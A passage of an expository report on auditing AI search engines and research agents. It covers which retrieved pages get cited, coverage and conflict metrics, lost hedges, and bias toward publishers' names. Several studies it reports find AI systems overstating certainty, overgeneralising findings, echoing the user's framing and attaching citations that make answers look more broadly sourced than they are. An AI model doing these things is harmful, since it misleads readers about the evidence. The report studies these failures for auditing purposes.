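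Even trivial changes in wording can affect the list. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, such as by changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. They scored the similarity of source lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to sources near the top. Google's AI Overviews scored 0.69 when the researchers ran the same query twice and 0.49 when they edited it. Ordinary Google results scored 0.86 and 0.74. Answers whose sources changed more also tended to change more in wording. Since even identical queries produced different lists, an auditor has to repeat each version of a question to learn how much of the difference comes from the wording.

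A slanted answer to a slanted question doesn't prove that the system retrieved slanted sources. *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (2024) found that about 81% of answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity supported a view stated or implied in the query. Narrow searches may have contributed, but models can do this without searching. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave six models 160 prompts that stated a user's belief, with no documents to consult. The answers shifted with the prompt's framing, even on factual subjects. To show that a question's wording changed what a system retrieved, an auditor has to compare the queries and the returned documents.

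### Pages found but not cited

The fraction of returned pages that ChatGPT cites is fairly small. Jiang and colleagues report these averages per run:

| ChatGPT version | Queries | Main pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The cited pages include supporting pages attached to a main reference, which users may not see as separate links. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 versions also answered fewer questions, so differences between versions may partly reflect which questions each answered. Even so, the GPT-5.4 version clearly searched much more than the GPT-5.5 version, and a reader would hardly guess this from their lists of about eight and seven sources, respectively.

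The returned pages also vary between runs. Over 20 runs of the same question, the GPT-5.5 version found an average of 132 different pages, counting supporting pages. About 45% of them appeared in only one run, and about 8% appeared in at least 14. The list under a single answer therefore includes only some of the pages from one of many possible searches.

Jiang and colleagues found that pages with longer excerpts in the search results were more likely to be cited. In the GPT-5.5 version, 16.9% of cited excerpts had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of uncited ones. Long excerpts may give the model enough evidence to write a sentence, or certain kinds of page may be more likely to have them. If length itself has an effect, a page could go uncited for a reason unrelated to the quality of its evidence.

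An earlier study, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models had a median of 10 pages in their search logs and 5 citations. The medians were 4 and 0 for Google's Gemini models, and 2 and 2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o models. Strauss and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for the difference between the pages a model read and the pages it credited.

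The gap is an uncertain measure of what a model read, because Strauss and colleagues treated every page in a log as one the model had used, and some may only have been search results. GPT-4o's perfect score is also doubtful. About 7% of its citations did not appear in its logs, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had removed many pages before releasing the logs.

A page may go uncited for reasons other than bias, such as repeating another source, coming from an unreliable site or having nothing to do with the question. But an uncited page can also shape the answer. For example, an agent might draft a strong claim, then delete it after reading a critical review. Citations are attached to sentences in the finished text, so there is nowhere to cite the review that caused the deletion. A reader also can't tell from the list whether an agent never found the review or read it and ignored it.

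Auditors also have to decide what counts as cited. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that Google's AI Overviews linked to an average of 5.8 pages in their text and 7.2 in the panel beside it. Selection ratios calculated from the two lists could differ, even for the same answer.

### Comparing citations with ordinary search results

Auditors who cannot see the full evidence pool often compare an AI answer's sources with ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. On average, 31.5% of the domains cited in an Overview were among the top five ordinary results and 48.0% were among the top ten, while 29.8% did not appear anywhere on the first page.

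Google describes its Overviews as backed by "top web results". The missing domains don't necessarily contradict this, because Google's system can generate several related queries, each with its own results. But they mean that Google didn't choose only from the first page of results for the user's query.

The cited domains missing from the first page had a slightly higher average credibility score than those that appeared there, 0.757 against 0.724. Only 3.4% of the missing references came from social media and similar platforms, compared with 18.5% of the others.

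The first page can still serve as a stated baseline. Social media and similar platforms made up 14.2% of the references in Overviews and 49.9% of the links on the first page, a selection ratio of 0.28. Like the differences Huang and colleagues measured, this ratio doesn't show which list is skewed.

The result can also depend on how much of the first page the auditor includes. The Overviews' sources were more credible on average than the full first page, but Xu and colleagues found them less credible than the top ordinary result alone (0.740 against 0.777). The right baseline therefore depends on whether a reader normally clicks on the first result or scrolls to the bottom.

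Grossman and colleagues found even less overlap when they compared individual pages. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either an Overview or the ordinary results for a query appeared in both. But in a smaller sample of queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's than with the sources in Google's own AI answers. Low overlap is thus weak evidence that an AI system has made a biased choice.

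It may be more useful to check which ordinary search results the AI left out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this for medical questions and found that AI Overviews did not cite 55.6% of the top five ordinary results. The ordinary results more often came from academic health systems and government health services, while the Overviews cited commercial health publishers more. Unlike an overlap score, this method identifies specific pages, which an auditor can read to see whether they merely repeat the answer or contain evidence that should have changed it.

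### How far search logs would help

One proposed solution is for developers to publish their search logs. Strauss and colleagues recommend that providers record, in a standard format, every retrieval step and the sources finally cited.

Such logs would list the returned, opened and cited documents, so an auditor could calculate the opened and cited ratios directly. The auditor could also tell whether an agent never received the other side's evidence or received it and didn't open it. The logs would also include the agent's queries. Most of Luna's repeated the user's guess, which would look suspicious even to someone who knew nothing about the pool.

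However, the logs would have to be complete, and outsiders currently get only part of the record. OpenAI's logs for GPT-4o apparently lacked many pages, and Jiang and colleagues could not see the queries in 261 of the 1,600 runs of the GPT-5.3 version. Developers could fix these gaps, and auditors may be able to get better records. The harder problem is that even a complete log does not show which sources were missing from the index or ranked too low for the engine to return, as in the twenty-study example.

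When Grossman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025, it never cited 21 popular publishers, including *The New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. Each had appeared in both ordinary Google results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites bar Gemini from using their content in its answers.

If these publishers are in the evidence pool, their selection ratio is 0 because of their own decision. A log of the pages returned to Gemini would contain only other pages, so an auditor might conclude that the model had considered everything relevant. Grossman and colleagues discovered the gap by comparing Gemini's results with other search results, then explained it by checking the publishers' websites.

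A search company could also log the pages it ranked below the cut-off and the rules that excluded other pages. This would uncover cases like the 21 publishers, but the log would not include pages the company never found or studies that were not online.

Outsiders can try to reconstruct the pool with other search tools, but the results so far are poor. Jiang and colleagues combined up to five pages of Google results with everything returned or cited in 20 runs through OpenAI's developer interface. The combined set contained only 26% of the pages and 49% of the websites that the GPT-5.5 version of ChatGPT had cited. Auditors could find more by running ChatGPT many times, but no number of runs would reveal a document missing from its index.

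Calculating the returned ratio therefore requires a pool that someone has assembled independently of the system under test. Systematic reviews provide one for some medical questions, because reviewers search several databases and list the studies that meet their criteria. Xiao and colleagues relied on such reviews in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. An auditor with such a review and a complete log could calculate the ratio at every stage. Most contested questions have no comparable list. For those, a log can show how an agent treated the documents it received, but not how well those documents represented the evidence.

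## Whether summaries represent their sources in proportion

An agent that receives a fair set of documents can still write an answer that draws mainly on one of them. Suppose an answer about rent control cites two studies that favour it and two that oppose it, but bases eight of its ten sentences on one of the favourable studies. The source list is balanced and every citation is correct, but the text leans heavily towards one side and could pass DeepTRACE's test for one-sidedness. Outsiders can investigate this kind of imbalance without a search log by comparing the answer with the pages it cites.

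Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of conflicting documents. When the documents took opposing perspectives, they supported 92.5% of the claims in GPT-OSS-20B's summaries, the highest rate of the seven models. But its summaries scored 34.5 for imbalance, on a scale from 0 (equal use of every document) to 100 (use of only one). With two documents, that score would mean one contributed about 67% and the other 33%. The other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 29.8 and 36.9.

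Document order explains part of the imbalance. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of opposing perspectives, the first document contributed 35.0%, when an equal share would have been about 22%. If the same happens with web results, a search engine's ranking affects both whether the model reads a page and how much weight the page gets.

These shares are Shapley values, but they are computed from a separate small model's probabilities, so they mainly measure how well each document fits the finished summary. As a check, Yang and colleagues removed documents from 72 examples. Removing the highest-scoring document lowered the writing model's own probability of producing the summary much more than removing the lowest-scoring one, so the shares probably do reflect some influence.

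### How *Answer Bubbles* measures coverage

Huang and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in AI search. Using 1,000 Google queries from around 2018 on each of 11 topics, they compared five systems: GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with search, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and ordinary Google results. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and three of the topics are music, entertainment and sport, so the results are only a rough guide to how current agents handle contested questions.

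To measure coverage, the researchers sampled 1,100 queries per system. A language model split each answer into individual factual claims, about 16 per answer. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and cut them into passages of about 100 words. A second model estimated the probability that each passage supports each claim. A page's score for a claim is the highest probability among its passages, and the page's coverage is its average score across the answer's distinct claims.

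Equal Coverage shows how evenly an answer draws on its sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* to compare groups of documents, such as positive and negative reviews. Huang and colleagues apply it to individual sources. For an answer with K sources, whose coverage values are p₁ to p_K and average m:

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − m| + |p₂ − m| + … + |p_K − m|) ÷ K

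Suppose an answer about a congestion charge makes ten claims and cites three sources. The city's evaluation supports eight of the claims, a newspaper article supports four, and a residents' group's page supports three:

| Source | Coverage | Difference from the average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| City's evaluation | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Newspaper article | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Residents' group | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.6, and dividing by three gives an Equal Coverage score of 0.2. Despite the name, a higher score means less equal coverage, and a score of 0 means coverage is perfectly equal.

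The score would be the same if the city and the residents' group changed places, so it can't show which kind of source benefits. Coverage Parity can, because it combines many answers and keeps the signs until the end:

Coverage Parity = the average, over all types of source, of |the mean difference for that type|

A mean difference of −0.2 across thousands of answers would mean that residents' groups were under-represented by an average of 20 percentage points. If they were over-represented in some answers as much as they were under-represented in others, the differences would cancel out. A system can therefore write many lopsided answers and still do well on Coverage Parity, provided it doesn't consistently favour the same type of source.

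Both measures start from the claims in the answer, so they can't detect what the answer leaves out of a source, which is a serious gap on contested questions. If a review gives five reasons for a policy and five against, and the answer repeats only the five in favour, the review still supports every claim and coverage is a perfect 1.

### Which sources the answers drew on

The three systems that cited sources were about equally uneven. Their Equal Coverage scores averaged 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search, 0.177 for Google's AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. Google shows an Overview for only some queries. When Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with search and AI Overviews on the 338 queries they could score for both, the difference was no longer significant.

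Some types of source consistently did better than others. The table shows how far each type's coverage was above or below the average for the sources in the same answer, in percentage points:

| Type of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | too few | −22.1 | too few |
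| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| First source cited | +1.5 | +3.2 | +12.8 |

Google's Overviews cited social media and forums fairly often, but these pages supported much less of the text than the other cited sources. Huang and colleagues call this a "citation-synthesis gap". A reader who sees Reddit in the list may assume that users' experiences shaped the answer, when nearly all of it could have come from an encyclopedia. The list then makes the answer look more broadly based than it is, which is a mild form of citation-washing. Wikipedia, by contrast, was the most cited site in all the systems and supported more of the text than the average source.

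The figures for short pages are much less reliable. Scoring a page by its best passage favours long pages, which have more chances to match a claim. If each passage had a 5% chance of wrongly counting as support, a page with one passage would get false credit for 5% of claims, and a page with twenty would get false credit for 64%.

Huang and colleagues checked this on a smaller sample by using the average passage instead of the best one. The gap for short pages went from −14.8 points to +1.8 for GPT-4o-mini with search, from −21.7 to −1.1 for Google, and from −14.5 to +0.7 for Perplexity. Much of the apparent penalty therefore comes from the scoring method. But averaging favors short pages, because every passage on another subject lowers a long page's score, so short pages may still be at some real disadvantage.

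Length could also explain part of the other gaps, since Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short. The reported check doesn't separate the effect of a page's length from that of its type.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show that a gap was unfair. Huang and colleagues say their metrics do not determine "whether a source deserved more or less representation", or whether the material an answer left out was redundant.

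### Lost hedges and broader claims

An answer can draw on its sources evenly and still overstate how certain they are. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search (40% lower) and 1.0% in Google's Overviews (60% lower). The share of words expressing certainty fell less, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49. In Perplexity's answers, tentative words were only about 13% less common than in the answers without search.

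Huang and colleagues suggest that AI search engines present findings more assertively than the sources warrant. The word counts can't establish this, because they compare answers with other answers, not with sources. A model without web access also has more reason to hedge than one that has just found the relevant page.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares original sentences with models' paraphrases more directly. In one example, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

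Between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites changed the certainty of the original, depending on the model and task. The rates were highest when models rewrote findings as news. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When the models worked on 500 whole abstracts, in tasks that included summarising them, they changed the certainty of fewer claims (15% to 25%), but raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another about certainty, though the model used to judge it was closer to their average view than a typical annotator was.

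Larger models also changed certainty, but not always in the same direction. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%, and GPT-5.4 in 46%. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases were roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

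Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse, which matters for research agents that pass notes from one model to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Summaries can also broaden a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: applying a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two once-weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option"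 for such patients, leaving out the doses and the length of the trial.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, whereas the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation in summaries of abstracts.

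These figures don't show how many summaries were false. A present-tense statement may be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original wording, without judging whether a broader claim was warranted. The models are also old, but the tendency seems to have persisted in at least some later ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping, unquantified statements for reporting science, while human respondents disliked them. More recently, Singha Roy and colleagues found overstated conclusions in reports from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

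If one side has firm findings and the other has only tentative ones, a summary that changes every "may" to "is" makes the weaker evidence look as strong as the other side's. Overstatement doesn't favour either side if it affects both equally.

### How models weigh documents that disagree

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for each side and required it to answer yes or no. They tested each paragraph against several opposing ones, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, which is how often the model chose that paragraph's answer. The models included LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

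Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line stating that the text was about the question, even though the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Relevance to the question therefore affected the models' answers more than features people use to judge credibility.

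Ignoring the references was arguably sensible, because a language model had added them to the paragraphs and the tested models could not look them up. A preference for text that merely repeats the question is harder to defend, and a publisher could easily exploit it. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and these ratings had little relation to the win rates.

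Newer models can also identify the better source and then fail to rely on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios to test how 13 models handle conflicting reports. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped these records and kept everything else the same. The table shows how this affected six of the models in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

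| Model | Correctly identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct. But if past accuracy is a fair guide and exactly one of the two reports is true, the better source's report is seven times as likely to be the true one, so a model that ignores the records is ignoring useful evidence. GPT-5.4 was influenced more by whether reports came from independent observations, which changed its choices by 70.2 points. The order of the text changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2.

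Instructions can change this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave two other Qwen models an organised list of the facts, then added a rule for weighing them. The rule raised the effect of swapping the records from about 25 points in one model and about 18 in the other to about 65 in both. Real documents seldom come with such a tidy record of past accuracy, so a research agent would usually have to work out each source's reliability itself.

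### ConflictScore and unacknowledged disagreement

A model that sides with one document can still tell the reader that another disagrees. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) designed *ConflictScore* to measure whether it does. The method splits an answer into claims and uses a language model to label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

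- ConflictScore-Count = (claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document) ÷ (all claims)
- ConflictScore-Ratio = the average, over all claims, of (contradicting documents) ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

In the paper's example, four of an answer's six claims have documents on both sides, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. This answer would get a perfect score on a standard check for support, because at least one document supports each claim.

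A suitably qualified claim avoids the penalty. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination and two others list medical exceptions. The claim that everyone should get vaccinated conflicts with the documents that list exceptions, but the claim that most people should, except those with certain medical conditions, conflicts with none of the four, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

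Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 examples from existing datasets. It scored an F1 of 0.94, where 1 would mean no missed conflicts and no false alarms. They then had three models write a three-paragraph report from conflicting documents on each of 100 topics, drawn from the contested questions that Wan and colleagues had collected. Between 50% and 56% of the claims had documents on both sides.

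Asking the models for balance barely helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's count score, where lower is better, was 0.513 with a basic prompt, 0.504 with a prompt that asked for caution and 0.502 with one that gave detailed rules for reporting conflicts. Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules (0.558) than with the basic prompt (0.539).

A balanced report can score badly under this method, so the result doesn't mean that half of each report was misleading. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the method may split the sentence into two claims, each of which the other study contradicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules helped so little.

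The scores can also help models correct their answers. Liu and colleagues told models about the conflicts in their evidence and had them answer again on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, though simply prompting it to take care with the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8%. GPT-4.1 mini gained only about one point. But in one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several retrieved documents claimed otherwise.

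### When unequal coverage is justified

One good reason for a summary to treat groups of documents unequally is that some documents repeat each other. Li and colleagues criticise the older standard of proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the summary's sentences to match its share of the documents. Suppose six hotel reviews all praise the view, while one complains about noise, one about breakfast and one about the lift. A summary with one sentence on each point breaks the proportional standard, because only a quarter of its sentences are positive, compared with two-thirds of the reviews. But each review supports exactly one of the four sentences, so Equal Coverage gives the summary a perfect score of 0.

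Equal Coverage is the better standard here, because the summary would otherwise have to repeat its praise for the view. But a reader who sees one compliment and three complaints may conclude that most guests were unhappy. Li and colleagues point out that models can use words such as "most" and "a few" to show how common an opinion is. The summary could use these words to avoid repetition without hiding the majority opinion.

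Duplicates are also a reason not to rely on a single measure. Suppose an answer takes half its claims from a news report that appears on two sites and half from an independent study. Each of the three pages supports half the claims, so Equal Coverage is again 0. The Shapley shares would be roughly 25% for each copy and 50% for the study. That is an imbalance of 25 on Yang and colleagues' scale, although the answer treats the two independent sources equally. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that diverse documents improve correctness a lot, while duplicates and paraphrases improve it little. That supports giving the copies little extra weight.

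Quality is a more controversial reason for uneven coverage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes equal contributions, which may be wrong when the quality of evidence varies. ConflictScore likewise weights a conspiracy website the same as an authoritative reference. Someone who wants answers to favour reliable sources would probably welcome the fact that Google's Overviews took little from forums, but would struggle to explain why all three systems under-represented government pages. Low coverage of a weak source is therefore not enough to show that a system judges quality well.

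Relevance can justify even larger differences. An answer about the effects of a minimum wage might make ten claims, citing a government page only for the date the law took effect and a review of the research for the other nine. If neither source supports the other's claims, their coverage is 0.1 and 0.9, and the Equal Coverage score is 0.4, more than twice the averages that Huang and colleagues found. This imbalance is a problem only if the government page also contains evidence about the law's effects that the review missed, and someone has to read the page to find that out.

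## Whether models judge the publisher or the content

A model may use little of a page because of what the page contains or because of who published it. Neither coverage scores nor citation counts can separate these two reasons. If a system cites the BBC more often than a small blog, the BBC's articles may be more relevant, or the search engine may have ranked them higher. Source preference is a tendency to favour or avoid a document because of its publisher when the content is equal. Researchers measure it by hiding or swapping the publishers' names and leaving the text unchanged.

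### What hiding and swapping names can show

Suppose a model repeatedly has to choose between two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Let T be the advantage that the left-leaning article gets from its text and N the advantage it gets from its publisher's name. If the two simply add up, the article's total advantage is:

- T + N with the names shown
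- T with the names hidden
- T − N with the names swapped

Half the difference between the first and third results is N, and their average is T. The result with hidden names gives a second estimate of T, and comparing the two estimates shows whether it was reasonable to add the effects. Citation counts give only T + N, which isn't enough to calculate either effect separately. Removing a whole document has the same limitation, because it removes the text and the publisher's name together.

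Experimenters also vary the order of the documents, since many models favour a particular position in the sequence. If the texts are fixed and the orders balanced, a consistent change after a swap must come from the names. But the swap doesn't reveal why a name matters, since a model could be responding to the outlet's political reputation, its fame or its record of accuracy.

### Left-leaning outlets and left-leaning text

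*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to news. It used AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news coverage and collects articles on the same event from different sides. Each of the 1,340 questions is about a 2024 event and comes with one left-leaning and one right-leaning passage, each about 89 words long. GPT-4o wrote the questions so that either passage could answer them. In a sample of 50 questions, human annotators found the two passages equally relevant 94% of the time.

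Five models answered every question with the passages in both orders, under instructions to cite only one passage. Dai and colleagues then calculated an index of citation preference:

Index = 100 × (citations of left-leaning passages − citations of right-leaning passages) ÷ (all citations)

An index of 10 means that 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning passage and 45 to the other. The last two columns of the table apply the sums above to the published results.

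| Model | Names shown | Names hidden | Names swapped | Due to name (N) | Due to text (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

All five models cited the left-leaning passages more often when the outlets' names were visible, and hiding the names reduced the skew. After the names were swapped, four of the models cited the right-leaning text slightly more often, because it now had a left-leaning outlet's name on it. GPT-4o is an exception to the paper's title, because it kept more than half of its skew with the names hidden, and the text contributed nearly twice as much to that skew as the name did.

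In one example, passages from CNN Business and Fox Business both said the US economy added 216,000 jobs in December. Llama-3.1-8B cited the CNN passage whether or not the publishers' names were shown. When the researchers swapped the names, it cited the Fox text and attributed it to CNN Business.

The models identified political leaning far more accurately from an outlet's name than from an article's text. GPT-4o identified the leaning of 64% of the articles from their content, where guessing would get 50%, and 99.8% from the outlet's name alone. A political preference is therefore possible but not established, because the left-leaning outlets in the collection may also be more famous or more accurate on average, and Dai and colleagues did not match the outlets on fame or accuracy.

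The wording of the question had a larger effect than the names. When GPT-4o answered questions it had written from the left-leaning passage alone, its index was 24.4. For questions it had written from the right-leaning passage, the index was −6.7. Swapping the names on neutral questions changed the index by only 6.5 points. Some of the wording effect is to be expected, since a question written from one passage will match that passage better.

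Dai and colleagues conclude that the influence of names follows the same pattern on slanted questions, but their figures show that two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, moved towards whichever text had the right-leaning outlet's name when the question was right-slanted. They may favour the outlet that seems to fit the question, which is a different fault from always favouring the left.

The skew appears to come from the language models rather than retrieval. When six standard retrieval methods ranked the same passages with the names shown, their indexes ranged from −2.8 to 1.6.

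### A larger test with three articles per event

Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 models and 3,855 news events from AllSides. Each model played an experienced news editor who received a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event and chose which one to publish based on journalistic standards. The researchers hid the publishers' names in one condition and showed them in another. In each of three other conditions, they swapped the names between two of the political groups. They also shuffled the articles to balance the order.

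Showing outlets' names substantially affected most of the larger models. Right-leaning articles were at a disadvantage even when the models saw only the text, and adding the names increased that disadvantage. When right-leaning articles appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models selected them. Smaller models from the same developers were affected much less by the names.

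In another condition, the researchers told the models, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". The instruction had little effect, and in some cases the models chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, the skew increased in nearly every case.

Neither paper explains why such instructions backfire. One possibility is that a model uses the outlet's name as evidence of whether an article is biased. Khan and colleagues' ordinary prompt already described a good article as unbiased, so following it could lead a model to choose outlets it associates with neutrality.

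A publisher's name can also change how a model judges an article it has already been given. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, attached the names of nine outlets to identical articles. Six leading models tended to judge an article as further left under a left-leaning outlet's name and further right under a right-leaning one. Invented names, such as "Millennial Times", also shifted the judgements.

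Park and Kim then had five of the models summarise the articles. The share of people and organisations that a summary presented negatively changed by 12 to 16 percentage points on average when an outlet's name was added. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so they probably include some ordinary variation between summaries. If the effect is real, a publisher's name can affect how a system weighs evidence even when it cites both sides.

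### Governments, newspapers and individuals

A model may know the history of a real outlet. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the sources and the facts. They tested 13 open models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, the tables describe a fictional woman, Sarah Kim, and differ only in her date of birth. The researchers might attribute one table to the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other to a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The model then has to choose a date.

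Their measure compares the probability of an answer with and without the sources:

Source preference = P(answer A | both sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 0.5 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.7 when the first date is attributed to the civil registry and the second to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 0.2. Subtracting the 0.5 removes any tendency to choose one date regardless of source. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

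Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with private people and social media users about level. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with any source to one marked as having none. They also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers. Eleven models showed the same order when they could also say that the question had no answer, an option most of them seldom used.

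Repetition reversed this order. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users and presented the users' claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference | Source the models then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
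| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

A claim deserves more weight when a second independent source supports it, but not when the same source repeats it. The models, however, seem to have responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Showing one user's table twice had almost as much effect as showing tables from two users, while naming a second user without repeating the table had a small effect. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

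On the open web, many pages repeat a single press release or news agency report. If research agents respond to repetition as these models did, a publisher could outweigh an official record by posting the same claim several times. But the experiment used identical tables, and the models had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Newer models may handle repetition better, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations.

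### Source preference in live search

All of these experiments gave the model its documents, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 agents search the web themselves. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers, none about political questions. A search returned up to ten results, each with a title, some text and a web address, and the agent could select several.

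Items from different websites are never identical, so Song and colleagues paired items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements from the user's request. A language model that couldn't see the sources judged which requirements each item met, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The researchers then ran each list repeatedly, shifting the items by one place each time so that every item appeared once in every position. This let them compare matched items at the same position. For example, they checked whether the agent selected a Booking.com hotel when it was third in the list, and whether it selected the matching Expedia hotel when that one was third. If the agent selected only one of the two, that hotel won, and if it selected both or neither, they tied.

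A site's average result would depend on which other sites it happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a method of rating competitors from the results of paired contests, in a version that allows ties. Each site *s* has a strength *r*, and the average site has a strength of 1. When sites *s* and *t* meet, the three possible results have these relative probabilities:

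- Only the item from *s* is selected: *r*ₛ
- Only the item from *t* is selected: *r*ₜ
- Both or neither: *ν* × √(*r*ₛ × *r*ₜ), where *ν* reflects how common ties are

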